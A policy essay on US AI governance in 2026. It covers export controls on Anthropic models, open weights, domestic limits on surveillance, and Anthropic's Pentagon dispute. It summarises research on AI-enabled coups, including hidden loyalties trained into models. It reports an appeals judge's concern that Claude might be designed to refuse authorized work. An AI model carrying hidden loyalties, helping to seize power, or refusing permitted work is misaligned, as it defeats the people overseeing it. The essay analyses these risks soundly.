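On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed offline for 18 days, until the department withdrew the controls. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Cody notes that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards and argues that the order was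 hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

It is unclear how much fear of China contributed to the order. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported jailbreaks, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order, a power over emerging technologies and a regulation mainly about foreign military intelligence. The order applied equally to civilians in Canada and spies in China. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

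Anthropic had never published these weights, and the order restricted use of the models even when the weights were not moved. US law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, as Lawfare explains. Whether a model's reply to a foreigner's question is also an export remains unsettled, according to the Harvard Law Review.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, since inspectors can track hardware by serial number but can't track copies of software. This is a strong objection to controls on a file that has already spread, but it is weaker here because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint. The company cut off access worldwide by midnight, which would have been impossible if people had been running the models on their own machines.

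### Who gains from closure

The June order illustrates one of the main arguments for open weights. Nobody can switch off a model that users have downloaded, and outside researchers can examine it without the developer's permission. If only a few companies hold the best models, a government that wants to control those models has only a few companies to pressure. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who approve models before release could demand concessions on speech, and that Washington could come to resemble Beijing.

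Aschenbrenner answers that a democracy does not keep its nuclear weapons in check by letting companies build their own arsenals. The comparison suits a superintelligence that can win wars, but not a model that mostly writes code and answers questions. Courts may also object to strict controls. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but still wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

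Since June, the administration has reviewed closed models more strictly than open ones. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In August, officials completed a testing framework for the most capable models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The government had still not published it by October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), but *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that it exempts American open-weight models.

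The exemption is backwards if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from foreign adversaries, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not a published one. It makes more sense as a way to compete with China, whose companies now publish the best open-weight models. Aschenbrenner had expected open models to matter less as costs rose. A two-year scorecard of his forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum calls this his clearest miss.

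Anthropic replies that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed ones, and that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best work private too. But in the scenario it fears most, China wins customers in poorer countries with models that are cheap, good enough, and can run on the customer's own equipment. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releasing and exporting models could give Chinese companies foreign markets.

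American developers could compromise by publishing models no better than the best Chinese ones already available. This would give the CCP little it didn't already have, and would offer other countries an American alternative. It resembles Aschenbrenner's exception, but the delay would depend on what China has published instead of on how much time has passed. American companies would still keep their most capable models closed, and foreign customers would have to weigh the extra ability of those models against the risk of another order like the one in June.

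## Do these writers also ask for limits on American institutions?

In June 2026, a US government order took two Anthropic models offline. Critics often say that these writers want to restrict how China's rulers use AI while leaving the US government free to use it as it likes. This criticism could mean that the writers ignore domestic limits, the laws and oversight that restrict what a country's own government, military and AI companies may do with AI, or that they trust the limits America already has and see no need for new ones.

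### What the Commission proposed

NSCAI devoted a chapter of its final report to privacy and civil liberties. The chapter's official summary, *Upholding Democratic Values*, describes how AI could combine scattered records into a "mosaic" of a person's movements and habits. The commissioners also worried that facial recognition was developing faster than the rules for police use of it.

Most of their remedies were procedures. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021) explains that NSCAI wanted Congress to require a risk report and an impact assessment for each significant new AI system involving Americans. Every national security agency would name an office to review such systems before use and document any risks it accepted. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security would check whether people could seek redress when an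 AI system violated their rights. NSCAI also wanted AI tools for auditing the agencies and a stronger Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which independently oversees counterterrorism programs.

These rules would make an agency write down what a surveillance system does and whom it might harm, but would not necessarily stop the agency from using it. The commissioners declined to "draw all of the lines" themselves and were confident that American institutions would adapt. In a footnote, they left it to Congress and the courts to decide whether the law adequately limits agencies that buy personal data from brokers. They were much more exact about chips, naming the machines to withhold, the allies to recruit and the size of the lead they wanted.

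Some of NSCAI's recommendations became policy, though not always because of NSCAI. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to assess AI that affects people's rights, but exempted national security systems, which were NSCAI's main subject. A separate framework for those systems followed in October and banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the civilian rules, and his budget office later issued looser ones. He also removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. NSCAI had wanted Congress to write its main reporting rules into law, which would have made them harder for a president to undo.

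CNAS has also written about limits at home. *Democracy by Design* (2020), by Kara Frederick, argued that the United States should answer illiberal uses of technology with a democratic model of its own, including better privacy protection. CNAS's later papers on smuggling and secure chips are weak evidence for or against the charge, because they are about enforcing trade rules and would not be expected to discuss limits on the FBI.

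### Who would command superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner fears a seizure of power inside the United States, mainly by companies. In *The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he says that if private companies built superintelligence, a chief executive might be able to overthrow the government. The company's staff could not stop the executive by refusing to help, because AI would have replaced most of them.

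He therefore expects, and prefers, a government-led project by 2027 or 2028. It might be a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, with a few hundred researchers working in a secure location. He thinks the project is necessary "regardless of the Administration."

He trusts the government because it already has the means to tyrannize Americans and doesn't use them. He says the US military could seize power tomorrow, but laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders stand in the way. He argues that these checks have lasted for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed when first tested. He wants Congress involved and suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, since the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice president. He also hopes that allied countries in the project would act as a check.

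This trust is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship, in which a ruler with obedient machines no longer needs people who might refuse. A general's refusal matters only if the order requires the general's troops. Once AI systems fly the drones and plan the operations, a president could give the order to them directly. Aschenbrenner sees this problem when a chief executive is in command, but not when a president is. Courts have a similar weakness, because judges rely on officials to carry out their rulings. Congress could still refuse funding while the project needed new data centers, but that power would shrink once the centers were running.

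A defender could answer that the project would need thousands of people in its early years, who could build in new checks before the machines replaced them. That is plausible, but somebody has to design the checks first, and Aschenbrenner himself says that hardly anyone has worked on how they would operate.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to take power even in an established democracy. The people who might do this include heads of state and military officers as well as company leaders. A leader might replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone might train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a few people might keep the best systems for hacking and military planning to themselves.

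Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, inspecting models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. In effect, the AI's refusal would replace the general's. But whoever controls the training can remove it, so outside inspectors would have to check the model the army actually runs, which would be harder in a secret project with a single chain of command.

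### Amodei's red lines

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei mostly discussed how to improve existing democracies, for instance with fairer legal decisions and better public services. By January 2026, he ranked democracies second on his list of feared actors, after the CCP.

Amodei feared that democracies could misuse AI too. Their safeguards normally prevent armies and spies from turning on the public, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards, which he said some democracies are already letting erode. He compared a democracy armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He also worried about AI companies because they control the models and could use them to manipulate millions of customers.

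He would use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate by that test. He was less categorical about autonomous weapons and AI military strategists, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He wanted close oversight of these, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

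In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* made his proposals more concrete. It asked for rules that would make autonomous weapons accountable to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. A judge or legal panel might hold an "off switch," or developers might train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate oversight. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans, including by police. He would also stop agencies from bulk-buying data that Americans have shared with private companies, an issue NSCAI had left open five years earlier.

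A further proposal is that people whom the government prosecutes or regulates should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. Otherwise, a small business with only an ordinary lawyer might face an agency whose models can search every filing the business has ever made. Amodei suggests treating this access as an extension of due process or of the right to counsel.

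He would also require any American ally that joins his proposed coalition of democracies to reject AI-powered repression and adopt similar safeguards. This goes beyond his 2024 entente strategy, but he doesn't say who would judge whether the United States had met the conditions.

Amodei's recent work does address domestic limits, but it can be criticized for backing them less concretely than his other proposals. Along with the June essay, Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework on job losses, and promised substantial money to support them. For chip controls, Amodei named two pending bills. He presented his civil-liberties measures as ideas to consider, without a bill or a promise of money.

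### Recording the street

Amodei's best example is a government that records every conversation in public places and uses AI to work out what people think. Suppose its microphones catch 1,000 words a day from each of 330 million people, or 330 billion words. A person listening for eight hours a day at 150 words a minute hears 72,000 words, so the government would need about 4.6 million listeners. If a model can process a million words for a dollar, the same work would cost $330,000 a day, plus microphones and transcription. The government could then link what each person said on different days and sort the public by loyalty.

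Export controls don't limit the US government's own use of AI, because the chips, the model and the government are all in the United States. Keeping the model's weights closed doesn't limit it either if the developer sells the government access.

Amodei thinks the recording would probably be constitutional, since the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches gives little protection to what people say within earshot of strangers. The courts might be stricter than he expects. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required police to get a warrant for extended records of a phone's location. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore program that filmed the city from planes. In both cases the judges were concerned with what many records reveal in combination, which is NSCAI's mosaic. The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts federal records of how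 people exercise free speech, with an exception for law enforcement. None of this clearly forbids the program, and a lawsuit could take years.

A new statute could forbid this surveillance. It would have to restrict the recording itself, because outsiders would find it hard to check how an agency searches recordings it already has. It would also need to cover local police as well as federal agencies, ban profiles of people's political opinions, let an independent body inspect the systems, and give people a right to sue. Restricting government purchases from data brokers would not be enough, because in this example the government makes the recordings itself. A bill to impose even this narrower limit passed the House in 2024 but never became law.

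### The dispute with the Pentagon

Without such a law, a supplier can try to write limits into its contracts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses, including offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded in fall 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

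Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a promise to obey the law would not rule out the surveillance Amodei feared.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, and he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

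Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government, and that the company could not alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose these penalties. Hegseth had used a 2010 law meant to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries against an American company in a dispute over contract terms.

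Anthropic lost a parallel case about a different supply chain law on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform work they considered authorized. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* had reported similar doubts at the May hearing, where Katsas called the model "unpredictable."

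The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

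The Pentagon's side has a good argument about who should decide how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Amodei can't easily dismiss this objection, since he also wants checks on AI companies. A contract is also a weak safeguard. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A law against mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose, so no chief executive would need a veto.

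### Does the foreign threat crowd out domestic law?

Democracies already use a lot of AI surveillance. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein found it in at least 75 of 176 countries, including 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. In Beraja and colleagues' later data on export deals, China and the United States were much closer.

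These figures show which countries have the technology but don't measure abuse. Rich countries can afford more of it, and a camera network supervised by a judge is very different from the one in Xinjiang. Still, democracies have plenty of this technology to regulate at home.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has argued that talk of a race with China gives those companies an excuse to avoid regulation at home. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made a similar connection in 2025, when they argued that a patchwork of rules would help China win. But the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the ban, and Amodei, who is among those most worried about China in this debate, had publicly opposed it. People can therefore believe in the foreign threat without treating it as a reason to oppose domestic limits.

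Defenders of these writers also say that different threats call for different tools. Congress can't pass a privacy law for Beijing, so it restricts chip exports, whereas Americans can sue their government or vote it out. This explains why NSCAI would recommend export controls for China and audits for the FBI, but not why the audits should be so much weaker than the controls.

Courts and elections also work poorly against secret programs. After 2001 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and from 2006 a secret court approved the collection. Most voters knew nothing about the scale of the program until Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later, but only after an insider had broken the rules. A surveillance agency run mostly by AI would employ far fewer people who could expose a secret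 program.
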